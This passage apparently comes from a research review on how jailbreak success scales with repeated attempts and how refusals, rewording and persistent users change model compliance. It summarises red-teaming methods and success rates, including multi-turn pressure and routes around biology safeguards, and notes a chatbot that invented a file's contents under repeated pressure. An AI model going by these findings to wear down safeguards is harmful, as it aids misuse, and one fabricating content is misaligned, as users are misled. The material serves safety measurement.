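The Beta distribution is assumed for convenience, and it fits the data well but not perfectly. It passed statistical tests in 9 of 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. In the other three, too many requests had a p near 0 or near 1 for a single smooth curve to fit. A given method may also never succeed on some requests, for example because a filter blocks every version of them. If a share π of requests has p = 0, ASR@N levels off at 1 − π however many attempts people make. With a limited number of attempts, it is hard to distinguish this ceiling from a slow power law.

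### Two quantities that people fit

Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to −log(ASR@N), whereas the Beta model gives a power law for the failure rate, 1 − ASR@N. The two quantities are nearly equal when success is close to 100%. At 90% success, −log(ASR@N) is 0.105 and the failure rate is 0.100, but at 10% success they are 2.30 and 0.90.

An exponent fitted to the failure rate therefore can't be used for −log(ASR), or vice versa. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the exponent is 0.21 for the failure rate and 0.28 for −log(ASR). Extending the failure-rate fit back to a single attempt gives an impossible failure rate of 158%, while the −log(ASR) fit gives a success rate of about 4%. This is a practical reason to fit −log(ASR) when the data include small N.

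The choice between the failure rate and −log(ASR) also affects how straight the curve looks. In the example with α = 0.4, the exponent for the failure rate is 0.19 between 1 and 10 attempts, 0.35 between 10 and 100, and 0.39 between 100 and 1,000. For −log(ASR), it is 0.43, 0.47 and 0.44 over the same ranges. The −log(ASR) curve therefore looks like a steady power law from the first attempt, though its exponent is slightly higher than α.

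### Forecasting many attempts from few

If the curve has a known shape, a tester can make a small number of attempts and extrapolate. Hughes and colleagues extrapolated from 1,000 attempts to 10,000, and their predictions differed from the measured success rates by a few percentage points on average. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* extrapolates from 100 attempts to 1,000. Its preferred method multiplies the failure rate observed at 100 attempts by (100/1,000)^α. In the worked example, a failure rate of 26.4% at 100 attempts gives a prediction of 10.5% at 1,000, and the exact value is 10.6%.

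The paper compares its forecasts with 10,000 recorded attempts per request. The abstract and the main results give an average error of 1.66 percentage points, while the introduction gives 1.25 for what appears to be the same comparison. A simpler method, which estimates p separately for each request and puts it into the usual formula, has a much larger average error of 12.04 points. It sets p = 0 for any request without a success in the first 100 attempts, so it treats many hard requests as unbreakable and its forecasts are too low.

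The average error somewhat overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because nearly every request succeeded in several of the 12 combinations, which left little room for error. For random augmentation alone, the average error was 2.8 points. The largest error was on GPT-4.1-mini, where the forecast was 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. The other errors were more often underestimates of success than overestimates, and underestimates are more dangerous for a developer.

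Testing more requests can improve estimates more than making more attempts at each one. In a simulation with α = 0.4, β = 4 and 10,000 total attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Ten attempts can't distinguish a p of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, so this precision depends on the Beta curve being accurate for requests that almost never succeed. With real data, using 80 of the 159 requests raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and using 40 raised it to 2.9.

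All of these forecasts apply only to more attempts of the same kind, scored by the same judge. The values of α and β are also specific to the requests used to fit them, so a developer can't measure them on a public test set and assume they hold for customers' requests.

### The dispute over the power law

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, March 2026) reported that the power law can give way to exponential behavior. The paper compared plain harmful requests with the same requests plus text that a program had crafted in advance to weaken refusals. It calls this prompt injection, although the instructions are not hidden in outside material. The failure rate fell roughly as a power law for the plain requests, but exponentially on small and medium-sized open models when the crafted text was added. A stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power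 law even with the crafted text.

Their basic explanation needs only one change to the mixture argument. Let p_min be the success probability that the hardest requests approach. For large N, the average failure rate is then proportional to

(1 − p_min)^N × N^(−ν),

where ν depends on how many requests lie close to that minimum. If p_min is zero, only the power law remains. If p_min is 1%, the first factor is 0.37 at 100 attempts and 0.00004 at 1,000, so it soon dominates. Crafted text that raises p on every request, including the hardest, would produce this change.

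Halder and colleagues also derive the two regimes from a physics model of disordered magnets. In the model, the crafted text acts like a magnetic field that pulls the output toward unsafe responses, producing a power law when the field is weak and exponential behavior when it is strong. They found similar trends in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on two sets of harmful requests and with two ways of crafting the text. However, the theory matches the data only qualitatively, and the curve they fit has one more parameter than a power law, so it would fit the data at least as closely whatever caused the bend. They list other limits, including that they used general-purpose crafted text and did not test models with additional safeguards.

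*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) disputes both the power law and the reason for the crossover. In the paper, p is approximately log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution with a similar middle, so the average failure rate falls faster than any fixed power of N, though still more slowly than an exponential. On logarithmic axes, the curve's steepness at a given N (its local exponent) rises roughly with log N.

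The experiments used five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Only two, the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, were tested on 400 requests with 10,000 attempts per request. The other three were tested on 100 requests with far fewer attempts. Most attempts added random noise to the model's internal numerical representation of the prompt, which an ordinary user can't do. A smaller test that randomly changed the prompt's characters gave the same general pattern.

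On Qwen2.5 7B, with the HarmBench judge, the local exponent was 0.24 at 100 attempts, 0.37 at 300, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. The Beta model allows a rise at small N, as the worked example showed, but its exponent should level off as N grows, and Biroli found no sign of that. No single request accounted for more than half of the remaining failures in this range, so the rise doesn't come from one unusual request. A continued rise would explain why forecasts based on the Beta model tend to underestimate success.

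The crossover to exponential decay has a different explanation, which is that the set of requests is finite. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once all the others have succeeded, the average failure rate is that request's failure rate divided by the number of requests. The average must then fall exponentially with further attempts, even if the wider population of requests follows some other law. When Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests, each curve followed the common one until the subset's hardest request dominated the average failure rate. This happened later in larger subsets, as expected if the crossover comes from the size of the set.

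False alarms can create the same bend. On Qwen2.5 3B, the crossover came after about 100 attempts when Granite Guardian, the main judge, scored the responses. Biroli labeled 500 responses by hand and found that only about 14% of those flagged by Granite Guardian were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench judge. On the 20 hardest requests, 2 of the 97 responses flagged by Granite Guardian alone were harmful. The apparent p of those requests therefore came almost entirely from false alarms, which kept p from getting close to zero. With the HarmBench judge, no crossover appeared within 10,000 attempts.

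Biroli also compared forecasts for 100 to 10,000 attempts. With Granite Guardian's labels, the log-normal model's estimate of the failure rate was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.6 to 1.9 for the Beta model. The log-normal model also did better with the stricter labels and, under those labels, on requests left out of the fit. But the fit used 300 responses to each of 100 altered prompts, or 30,000 responses per request, three times the largest number of attempts forecast. The comparison is therefore good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that the model can forecast accurately from far fewer responses.

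The two papers partly test different conditions. Halder and colleagues saw exponential behavior with crafted text, while Biroli studied random changes and excluded attacks that improve step by step. The finite-set explanation could still apply to the crafted text. Such text would raise p on every request, so the hardest one would need fewer attempts and the bend would appear at a smaller N. Repeating the experiment with many more requests and a well-checked judge would help distinguish the two explanations. If the bend moved to larger N as the set grew, that would favor Biroli's account. If it stayed in place, the attack probably does give every request a minimum chance of success.

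The choice between the Beta and log-normal distributions matters less for a person retrying by hand than for a script. Their forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts on Qwen2.5 3B, but diverged within a few hundred on the 7B model. Under either distribution, heterogeneity slows the growth of average success. The two differ mainly on the last few percent of requests after thousands of attempts. The evidence for a drifting exponent comes from small models released in 2024.

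### One request many times, or many requests once

The curves so far describe repeated attempts at the same request, but a provider also faces many users who each ask for something different. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* covers both cases. If each attempt uses a new, randomly chosen request, its chance of success is the average p, and the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − average p)^N. Using the average p this way gives the wrong answer for retries of the same request. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, 100 attempts at 100 randomly chosen requests are over 99.9% likely to include a success, compared with 74% for 100 attempts at one randomly chosen request.

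At the scale of a public service, the average can be hard to measure because a few rare requests may account for most of it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate this risk from a small test. They measured p for each of several hundred queries, including those whose first response was harmless, and studied how the highest values grow as the set gets larger.

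They distinguish three kinds of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest p among n queries. Behavior frequency is the share of queries with a p above a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful response when each query gets a single response:

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

Worst-query risk can be low while aggregate risk is high. If a million users each send a query with a one in a million chance of a harmful response, the chance that at least one of them gets such a response is 63%.

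To forecast the highest p, Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score, −log(−log p). They fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, then extend it to rarer queries. This amounts to a power law between −log p and that share. For example, if the top query in 100 has a p of 10^(−8) and the top query in 1,000 has a p of 10^(−6), the exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, or by a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor twice more gives a p of about 3 in 100,000 for the top query in 10,000, and about 4 in 10,000 for the top query in 100,000.

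Their main test of misuse covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 automatically generated queries for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and the versions of each from before safety training. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test set sizes, forecasts of the highest p were that close 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

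The method did better than a log-normal alternative, which had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the method. This isn't evidence against Biroli, whose log-normal model assumes that log p follows a bell curve, while the alternative here assumes that the score −log(−log p) does. The two models also concern different ends of the distribution, and a curve that fits well at one end may be badly wrong at the other. Average success after many retries depends on the requests with the lowest p, whereas the risk across a large number of users often depends on those with the highest.

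Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as real use and that users don't adapt to refusals. The forecast is based on ten queries, so it can change a good deal between test sets. Most of the results measure the probability of a particular harmful text or keyword, which takes less compute to calculate than whether a full response would help someone.

Retries add to this risk. If each user makes N independent attempts, every factor (1 − p_i) in the formula for aggregate risk becomes (1 − p_i)^N. If a million users each have a one-in-ten-million chance of getting a harmful response per attempt, the chance of at least one harmful response is about 10% if each asks once and 63% if each asks ten times. Ten attempts per user have the same effect on aggregate risk as ten times as many users.

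## Does an earlier refusal change the odds of the next attempt?

After a refusal, a person can start a new conversation or continue the old one. A new conversation normally doesn't include the earlier attempt, so the same prompt has the same chance of success as before and the formula for independent attempts applies. In a continued conversation, the earlier exchange is part of the model's input, and every token of the next response depends on it.

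Even a modest change in the chance of success matters over several attempts. Suppose an attempt in a fresh conversation succeeds 5% of the time. Ten fresh attempts then have a 40% chance of at least one success. If a visible refusal halves the chance for each later attempt in the same conversation, to 2.5%, ten attempts there have a 24% chance of at least one success. If a refusal instead doubles it, to 10%, they have a 63% chance.

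An earlier refusal could either lower or raise the odds that the next attempt succeeds. A language model tends to continue a text in the way it began, which makes a second refusal more likely after a first. The model may also recognize repeated requests as an effort to get around its rules. But it may comply under repeated pressure, or because the follow-up adds context that makes the request look legitimate. If the model has already given part of an answer, its tendency to continue in the same way may also make it more likely to give the rest.

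Observing conversations alone won't show which effect is stronger. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites Singhania and colleagues (2025), who ran automated attacks over several turns and found that attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations that opened with a refusal. Much of that drop may come from differences between the requests rather than from the refusal. To isolate the refusal's effect, researchers have to keep the request the same and change only the conversation history.

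### Scripted refusals

*Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used 3R-Bench, a set of 150 cybersecurity questions from a public forum. Three experts chose 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk questions. The ambiguous questions could help attackers as well as defenders, or left it unclear whether the person asking had permission. The main comparison tested the 50 ambiguous questions on eight models, for a total of 400 request-model pairs.

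Each model received the request on its own and at the end of two scripted conversations. In both scripts, the user had already asked the same thing twice and received the same reply each time, a refusal in one script and an acceptance in the other. The researchers wrote these replies but presented them as the model's own. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the eight models tested, classified each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Three experts reviewed 200 of the labels and, after discussion, confirmed them all.

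| Comparison | Asked directly | After refusals | After acceptance of an unrelated task | After acceptance of the same request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main: 50 requests, 8 models | 75.3% | 57.8% | not tested | 81.0% |
| Control: 20 requests, 8 models | not reported | 41.9% | 67.5% | 76.9% |
| Repeats: 20 requests, 5 models, 3 responses each | 93.0% | 74.3% | not tested | 90.0% |

Compliance was 17.5 percentage points lower after the fabricated refusals than when the researchers asked directly (95% interval 12 to 23 points). It fell on all eight models, but by very different amounts. GLM-5 dropped from complying with 38 of the 50 requests to 19, while Qwen3-Next 80B dropped from 48 to 46. Most of the lost compliance became partial answers, which rose from 76 to 128 of the 400 responses, while outright refusals rose from 9 to 35.

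The evidence that an earlier acceptance raises compliance is weaker. Compliance rose by about 6 points in the main comparison but fell by 3 in the repeats. It had little room to rise in the repeats, since the models already complied with 93% of those requests when asked directly.

The control tested whether earlier replies affected compliance only when they concerned the same request. Compliance was 25.6 points higher when the history showed the model accepting an unrelated, routine task than when it showed the model refusing the request. Showing the model accepting that request added another 9.4 points. Most of the gap between the acceptance and refusal histories therefore didn't depend on the model appearing to have agreed to this particular request. The control didn't include refusals of an unrelated task, so it can't show whether any refusal would lower compliance or only a refusal of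 the same request.

Some of the drop in compliance after refusals may have another cause. In another part of the study, the researchers led up to a task with a neutral dialogue that explained it, discussed its feasibility and gave a limited example. Compliance on 75 requests of all three kinds fell from 74.2% to 57.2%, about as much as it fell after refusals, although the dialogue contained no refusal of the request. Even on benign requests, compliance fell from 199 to 180 of 200 responses. The final message in these dialogues asked for another version of the example, so it differed from the direct request. Still, comparing scripted refusals with scripted acceptances is more reliable than comparing either with a direct request, because both scripts have the same number of turns.

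These results don't transfer easily to real refusals. The researchers placed fabricated refusals before requests that the models granted three times out of four, whereas real refusals mostly follow requests that are much less likely to succeed. They didn't test refusals before the 50 high-risk requests, which matter most for misuse. A real refusal may also give a reason or offer an alternative, and few people would send exactly the same message three times.

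### Refusals that the model wrote itself

Jordan used real refusals instead of fabricated replies by first asking the model for something it would decline. The main experiment tested nine commercial models on 60 questions, each asking for one negative opinion about a type of institution, such as airlines. In one condition, which 3R-Bench lacks, the model had just declined a request on an unrelated topic.

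An earlier refusal on an unrelated topic lowered compliance by 12 to 31 points on five models, including both of Google's and both of OpenAI's. It raised compliance by 17 points on Claude Opus 5 and 11 points on Claude Opus 4.5, and made no clear difference on the other two models. As in 3R-Bench, an ordinary earlier exchange also affected compliance, which was about 18 points lower on average when the conversation began with a harmless factual question that the model answered.

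In another condition, the model first declined a larger and more extreme version of the question. Opus 5 then answered the smaller version 65.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% when asked directly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Jordan suggests that models tend to stay consistent with what they have just declined. A model that won't present a ranking as objective fact can still offer an opinion without contradicting itself, but a shorter version of instructions it has declined to write is covered by the same refusal. This fits the finding that no model became significantly more compliant on requests from public test sets, most of which asked for usable material. The explanation is still only inferred from behavior, and it doesn't account for the differences between model families.

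The smaller question also isn't a retry of the larger one, because it asks for less. Rewording can cause the same problem. When Jordan turned 265 refused requests for usable content into requests for an explanation of the same topic, 263 of the new versions drew no refusals in four attempts. A tester who counted those answers as successful retries would wrongly conclude that rewording almost always works.

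### Long conversations with a persistent user

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) found that models became less safe as a user persisted. The study tested three open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 26B, on one request for specialized medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played the user, with instructions to keep pursuing the original goal. An automated classifier, Llama Guard 4, labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

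In the shorter experiment, each side produced two alternative messages at every step, and the researchers followed every branch through six replies. In the longer one, they followed 2,500 conversations for each model and request through 51 replies. Depending on the model and request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. By the sixth reply the share was 38% to 61%, and by the fifty-first it was 15% to 44%.

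Each figure is the share of replies that were safe at that point, not the share of conversations that had stayed safe until then. If attempts were independent and p were constant, this share would have stayed level. So the chance of an unsafe reply must have risen during the conversations, unless the classifier became stricter as they went on. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that an increasingly adversarial conversation may influence the classifier's labels, and they didn't compare the classifier with others or with human reviewers.

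This is compatible with 3R-Bench, where refusals made the next response more restrictive, because 3R-Bench's scripted histories contained only refusals. These conversations continued after unsafe replies, which stayed in the history.

Both findings can be true. Suppose the first reply has a 10% chance of being unsafe. After a refusal, the chance that the next reply is unsafe is half that, 5%. After an unsafe reply, it is 90%. The share of unsafe replies rises from 10% at the first reply to 23% at the sixth and 33% at the fifty-first. Most conversations continue with refusals for a while, but more of them turn unsafe over time, and those that do tend to stay unsafe.

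This is probably the main reason for the conflict, though Salmani and Lewis didn't isolate its effect. Their simulated user also wrote each message in response to the previous reply, a form of directed search, whereas 3R-Bench repeated a fixed request. The classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe later in the conversations, while the model's replies continued to get worse. Requests becoming more openly harmful therefore can't explain the decline, but Salmani and Lewis point out that indirect requests might. The studies also tested different models. 3R-Bench included large commercial models, and Jordan's results show that even models from one developer can react to a refusal in opposite ways.

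A direct test would measure how often the next reply is unsafe in conversations that have had no unsafe reply so far. If that rate fell or stayed level as refusals accumulated, concessions would be the more likely cause of the decline. If it rose, persistence alone would be weakening the refusals. Salmani and Lewis should be able to calculate this from the conversations they already have.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behavior by AI systems, has a related measure of dependence between turns. It divides the rate of later violations after a first reply with a violation by the rate after a clean one. In the benchmark's simulated conversations, this ratio was above 1, meaning that later violations were more common when the first reply contained one. This ratio can't separate the influence of history from heterogeneity either.

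### Pushing back and explaining

A follow-up can simply press the model or give it new information. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 398 requests that sound harmful, each paired with a harmless purpose. A language model wrote the user's follow-ups according to a fixed plan. Some objected to the model's reply, merely acknowledged it, or reworded the request. Others explained the purpose, asked again with the purpose made clear, or moved to a related question.

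The researchers tested 14 models in conversations with two to six replies. For each request, they wrote a checklist of about 18 pieces of information that would serve the harmless purpose. The first reply covered 11% to 38% of the checklist, depending on the model. By the end of the conversation, coverage had reached 37% to 75% if the user had clarified the purpose at least once, and 15% to 50% if the user had not.

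Coverage rose by 5 to 20 points even when the user added no information. This total can only go up, as with ASR@N, because an item counts as soon as any reply includes it. Individual replies became less useful, with average coverage falling from about 24% of the checklist in the first reply to about 17% in later replies when the user clarified nothing. Persistence can therefore help overall even if each later attempt is less likely to help than the first.

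Zheng and colleagues found that replies to objections and rewordings covered 7 points less of the checklist than the model's average reply. That average includes replies to clarifications, which covered 9 to 16 points more. They say that pushing back reduces how much help users get, but the comparison doesn't show that someone who objects or rewords does worse than someone who resends the original prompt in a fresh conversation. Replies to acknowledgments covered the least. They suggest that models become more cautious when users disengage, but a simpler explanation is that an acknowledgment gives the model nothing to answer.

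Clarification also led to more harmful replies, and the increase varied greatly between models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, another model judged the first reply harmful in 7.9% of conversations, and at least one reply harmful in 12.2% of conversations with clarification. On Qwen3-Next 80B, the figures were 9.4% and 65.0%. More replies alone would produce some increase, but even if every conversation had six replies, each with an independent 9.4% chance of being harmful, only 45% would contain a harmful one. Clarification evidently made harmful replies more likely on Qwen3-Next. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same calculation with four replies, the average in the study, gives 28%, well above the actual 12.2%.

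A firm refusal at the start offered little lasting protection. In conversations with clarification, the highest harm score averaged 3.0 to 3.3 on a five-point scale, whether the first reply had given no useful information, a little or a lot. But in the paper's regression, a first reply one point more harmful predicted a highest score about 0.56 points higher.

A rise in compliance after clarification is not always a safeguard failure. The harmless purposes came from an earlier dataset in which human annotators judged whether each request was safe in a given context. A model that answers once it knows the context may be doing what those annotators would want, even if its answer resembles one to the original, harmful-sounding request. But the model can't verify the stated purpose, and a person with harmful aims could give the same explanation. An estimate of misuse risk should therefore count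 any release of dangerous content, whatever reason the user gave, while a test of the model's judgment should measure whether the answer was appropriate given what the user had said.

### Conversations compared with fresh attempts

A conversation with ten replies gives the safeguard ten chances to fail, so an attack would usually succeed more often in it than with a single prompt, even if earlier turns had no effect on later replies. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that an apparent advantage of multi-turn attacks may reflect only a larger search budget. A fair test compares a conversation of k replies with k fresh attempts at the same request, each in a new conversation. If the two succeed equally often, a risk estimate can treat the conversation as resampling.

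Suppose single prompts succeed 5% of the time and ten-reply conversations succeed 35% of the time. The conversations should be compared with ten fresh attempts, whose success rate depends on how the 5% average is spread across requests. If every request has a 5% chance per attempt, ten fresh attempts succeed on 40% of requests, which is better than the conversations. If half the requests have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half never succeed, ten fresh attempts succeed on only 33% of requests, which is slightly worse. The tester therefore has to run the fresh attempts to learn whether conversations add anything, because the average single-attempt rate isn't enough to tell.

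Some evidence supports treating turns in a conversation as roughly equivalent to separate attempts. *PersistBench* (2026) tested whether models misuse what they remember about a user. The rate of failure anywhere in a conversation was often close to the rate of at least one failure in three single-turn attempts. Nobody in those conversations was pressing the model to break a rule, so the result is at most a parallel for refused requests.

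In *APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that handle payments, almost all of the advantage of multi-turn attacks came from one category, in which 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts. In all the other categories combined, 9 of about 36,000 single-turn attempts and 18 of about 34,000 multi-turn attempts succeeded, a difference that a few extra turns per conversation could easily produce. Averaging over all the attacks would hide the fact that conversation made a large difference to only one kind. The test measured whether payments went through, not whether models refused.

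Repeated attempts within a conversation are not always equivalent to fresh attempts. In Salmani and Lewis's long conversations, the share of unsafe replies rose from at most 15% to at least 56%, whereas fresh attempts with a constant p would have kept it level. In 3R-Bench, compliance after two refusals was lower than in a fresh conversation. An analyst who treats a conversation as a series of fresh attempts could therefore underestimate the risk in the first case and overestimate it in the second.

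The two errors are not equally serious, because users can choose which history the model receives. They can start a new conversation to return to the original p if a refusal has lowered their chances, or stay in the same one to build on a partial answer. The protection that a visible refusal provides therefore depends on how often real users start over.

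## What do ordinary users do after a refusal?

The persistent users in the experiments on long conversations were scripts, or language models instructed to keep going. Real people can repeat the request, reword it, argue, open a new conversation, try another service or give up. To estimate the risk, we need to know how many people do each, and there is much less evidence on this than on how models respond.

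Much of that evidence also concerns capability refusals, where a chatbot declines because it lacks the knowledge or tools for the task, rather than safety refusals, where it declines because the request breaks a policy. Persistence rarely helps after a capability refusal, since a model with no internet access can't open a web page however often someone asks. After a safety refusal, another attempt has some chance of working because the model may be able to answer. People may also react differently to the two kinds. Someone who learns that a request breaks the rules may worry about their account, or may think a better explanation will get the request accepted. How often people try again after one kind of refusal is therefore only a rough guide to how often they do after the other.

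### When ChatGPT disappoints

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, asked 107 people to submit conversations from their last 30 days of ChatGPT history that had disappointed them. They sent in 307 conversations containing 511 disappointing responses. For each response, participants explained what was wrong, identified any later message in which they had tried to fix the problem, and rated how well it had worked. After removing unreliable and unsuitable entries, the researchers analyzed 377 responses in 249 conversations, all with GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date.

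| What the user did next | Share | Average rating of how well it worked (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave more detail about what they wanted | 38.4% | 6.0 |
| Nothing further | 34.4% | no rating |
| Pointed out or questioned an error | 15.3% | 4.2 |
| Repeated the request or asked for another response | 9.4% | 4.0 |
| Changed the task | 2.5% | 5.2 |

Few people sent the same prompt again. Identical prompts and slight paraphrases together made up about 6% of the actions, and the paper doesn't separate the two, so plain resampling must have been rarer. If people behave similarly after safety refusals, we can learn little about ordinary users from success rates for plain resampling, because most of those who continue change what they write.

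The table probably overstates how persistent a typical person is. When Kim and colleagues averaged over users instead of responses, the share who did nothing rose from 34% to 47%. One likely reason is that persistent people can submit more responses. Someone who fails ten times in a row can submit ten disappointing responses, nine of them followed by another attempt, while someone who gives up at once submits only one.

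Only 27 of the responses were refusals, and they included both kinds. The category covered replies in which ChatGPT avoided a controversial subject, declined to give an opinion, or explained that its information stopped at a certain date. The researchers say that users often did nothing further after these replies, and often ended the conversation, but give no percentage in the text. If users also give up more readily after safety refusals, the two-thirds who tried something after a disappointing response would be too high an estimate of r, the continuation probability. But 27 mixed cases are weak evidence that they do.

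It is also unclear how often the next message worked. The paper reports that users resolved 58% of the problems they tried to fix and 28% of all problems, but these figures are inconsistent. If users tried to fix 66% of the problems and resolved 58% of those, they resolved about 38% overall. If the overall figure was 28%, they resolved about 42% of the problems they tried to fix. Either way, "resolved" means that the user was content with help on an ordinary task, such as a translation or a piece of code, which is very different from obtaining content that a safeguard was meant to withhold.

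Users who rated their knowledge of language models as low were more likely to do nothing (38.9% of actions, compared with 30.9% for those with high knowledge). They were also more likely to repeat themselves (14.5% compared with 6.1%), and gave repetition an average rating of 2.4, compared with 5.1 among the more knowledgeable. This is some evidence that unskilled people who persist tend to do so in the least effective way, though most of these cases did not involve refusals.

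The method also misses some retries. Participants chose follow-up messages from the conversation they had submitted, so someone who opened a new conversation or went to another service would probably count as having done nothing. The researchers discarded conversations held for fun or to test the system. That makes sense in a study of practical use, but people who test a chatbot's limits may be among the most likely to persist after a safety refusal.

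### Repeated requests in a public log

A log that links each user's conversations can reveal some retries that don't appear within a single conversation. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024, with a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It includes a scrambled version of each user's internet address, so researchers can follow users across conversations, but only imperfectly, because a person can have several addresses or share one with others.

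*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) used WildChat to study people who asked a chatbot to do something it had no means of doing, such as reading a web page, running code or drawing a picture. Language models screened 11,429 English conversations containing Python code, and the researchers read the ones that looked relevant. They found 450 with such a request. In 138 of these (31%), the chatbot explicitly said that it couldn't do something.

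After these capability refusals, one user accepted the explanation, and others pasted in the text they had wanted the chatbot to fetch. Another user asked for graphs over five turns, although the chatbot had said it couldn't create images. Another kept asking to see the contents of a file until the chatbot made some up. A study that counted any answer as a success would include that last case, even though the user never saw the file's real contents.

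Users repeated some impossible requests more than others. Users at 144 addresses asked for internet access, and those at 26 of them (18%) did so in more than one conversation. The repeat rate was 10% for running code, 9% for calculations and zero for pictures and other non-text output, which users at 62 addresses had requested. The chatbot explicitly refused in 63% of the conversations about non-text output, but in only 25% of those about internet access, where it could more easily pretend to comply.

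Users may have learned from a clear refusal that asking again was pointless. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that users who met a visible failure may instead have taken the task elsewhere and so disappeared from the log. The difference matters a great deal for safety refusals, because users who go elsewhere continue the search with another provider, where the first one can't see it, instead of giving up.

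These return rates don't measure retries of the same request, because the researchers removed most retries before calculating the rates. To get a variety of requests, they dropped 29 exact copies and 47 near-copies from the same address out of 953 conversations, about 8% in total. Some of these presumably came from people starting over after an unsatisfactory answer. Others may have come from people who wanted a second version of a good one, and the researchers don't report how many followed a refusal. In an earlier random sample of 500 conversations, the researchers had seen few cases of people repeating a prompt.

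The study also provides little evidence about safety refusals, since the researchers didn't count prompts that looked like formulaic jailbreaks. Safety refusals can also be hard to distinguish in a log from refusals caused by a lack of ability. In one conversation, the chatbot declined to collect data from a website, saying this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies, but it actually couldn't do it because it had no internet access. Sorting refusals by their stated reason would misclassify this one.

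WildChat is public, so researchers could use it to directly measure how often users retry after safety refusals. They would need to find the refusals, then look for later requests from the same IP address with the same aim, including reworded ones. The results would describe how people used models from 2023 and 2024, but people's habits may change more slowly than the models.

Logs from sites where people compare models would be harder to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use one such dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, because its interface resembles a game in which users set 25 models against each other. A person who sends a refused request to a second model there may only be comparing the models.

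### Novices and biology safeguards

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) makes the most striking claim about real people and safeguards. "Dual-use" knowledge has both legitimate and harmful applications, and "in silico" work is done on a computer. The study recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Some used language models, some used ordinary internet search, and a small group alternated between the two. The tasks came from eight sets of questions and programming problems, with time limits of up to 13 hours.

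Participants in the language model condition could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Opus 4 added partway through. The results therefore don't describe the safeguards on current models. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, after statistical adjustment. This gain shows that participants got useful help, but not whether they had to overcome any refusals to get it.

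According to the abstract, 89.6% of the participants with models "reported little difficulty" obtaining dual-use information despite safeguards, but most of them may have reported nothing on the subject. After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone. The suggested questions asked when the models had been unhelpful or frustrating, but none asked about safeguards. A language model then searched this text for signs that the writer had struggled with safety filters or refusals. It found them for 10.4% of the participants with models, and the 89.6% figure counts all the rest.

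A participant who didn't mention safeguards may never have been refused. They may also have been refused and then reworded the request without much trouble, switched to another model, or dropped the question and written about something else. Only rewording and switching would count as persistence. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many refusals or retries there were, so the study doesn't show that novices wore the safeguards down. We would expect this result if the models blocked few requests, but the study doesn't establish that either.

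When the researchers gave four models the longest task without a human user, two refused most or all of the prompts. A participant who got such a refusal could have switched to another model in the same tool, which would take much less persistence than trying to get the first one to comply.

The paper reports another measure, called "LLM refusal", which appeared at least once for 24.7% of the group with models. But it also appeared for 22.1% of the control group, who had no models that could refuse them, so it can't be a reliable count of refusals. It is also unclear what the percentages count, because those for the group with models are all consistent with a denominator of 77, which is more than the number of people in the whole study.

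The participants differed from ordinary users in ways that could affect persistence. All were novices in biology, but some had experience writing prompts or evaluating language models. According to the paper, they included expert red teamers, who professionally look for failures in AI systems. They were also paid by the hour to work on problems for a long time, which gave them more reason to continue after a refusal than a curious person at home has, though possibly less than someone determined to cause harm.

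In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues suggest that refusals may lead determined users to look for other routes, and that a plausible but misleading answer might deter them better. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they report no measurements that test it. They may already have the data to do so, since their software recorded every query except those to Google's Deep Research feature. They could count the safety refusals, see what each participant did next, and check whether the next attempt produced the missing information.

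### Disliking a refusal

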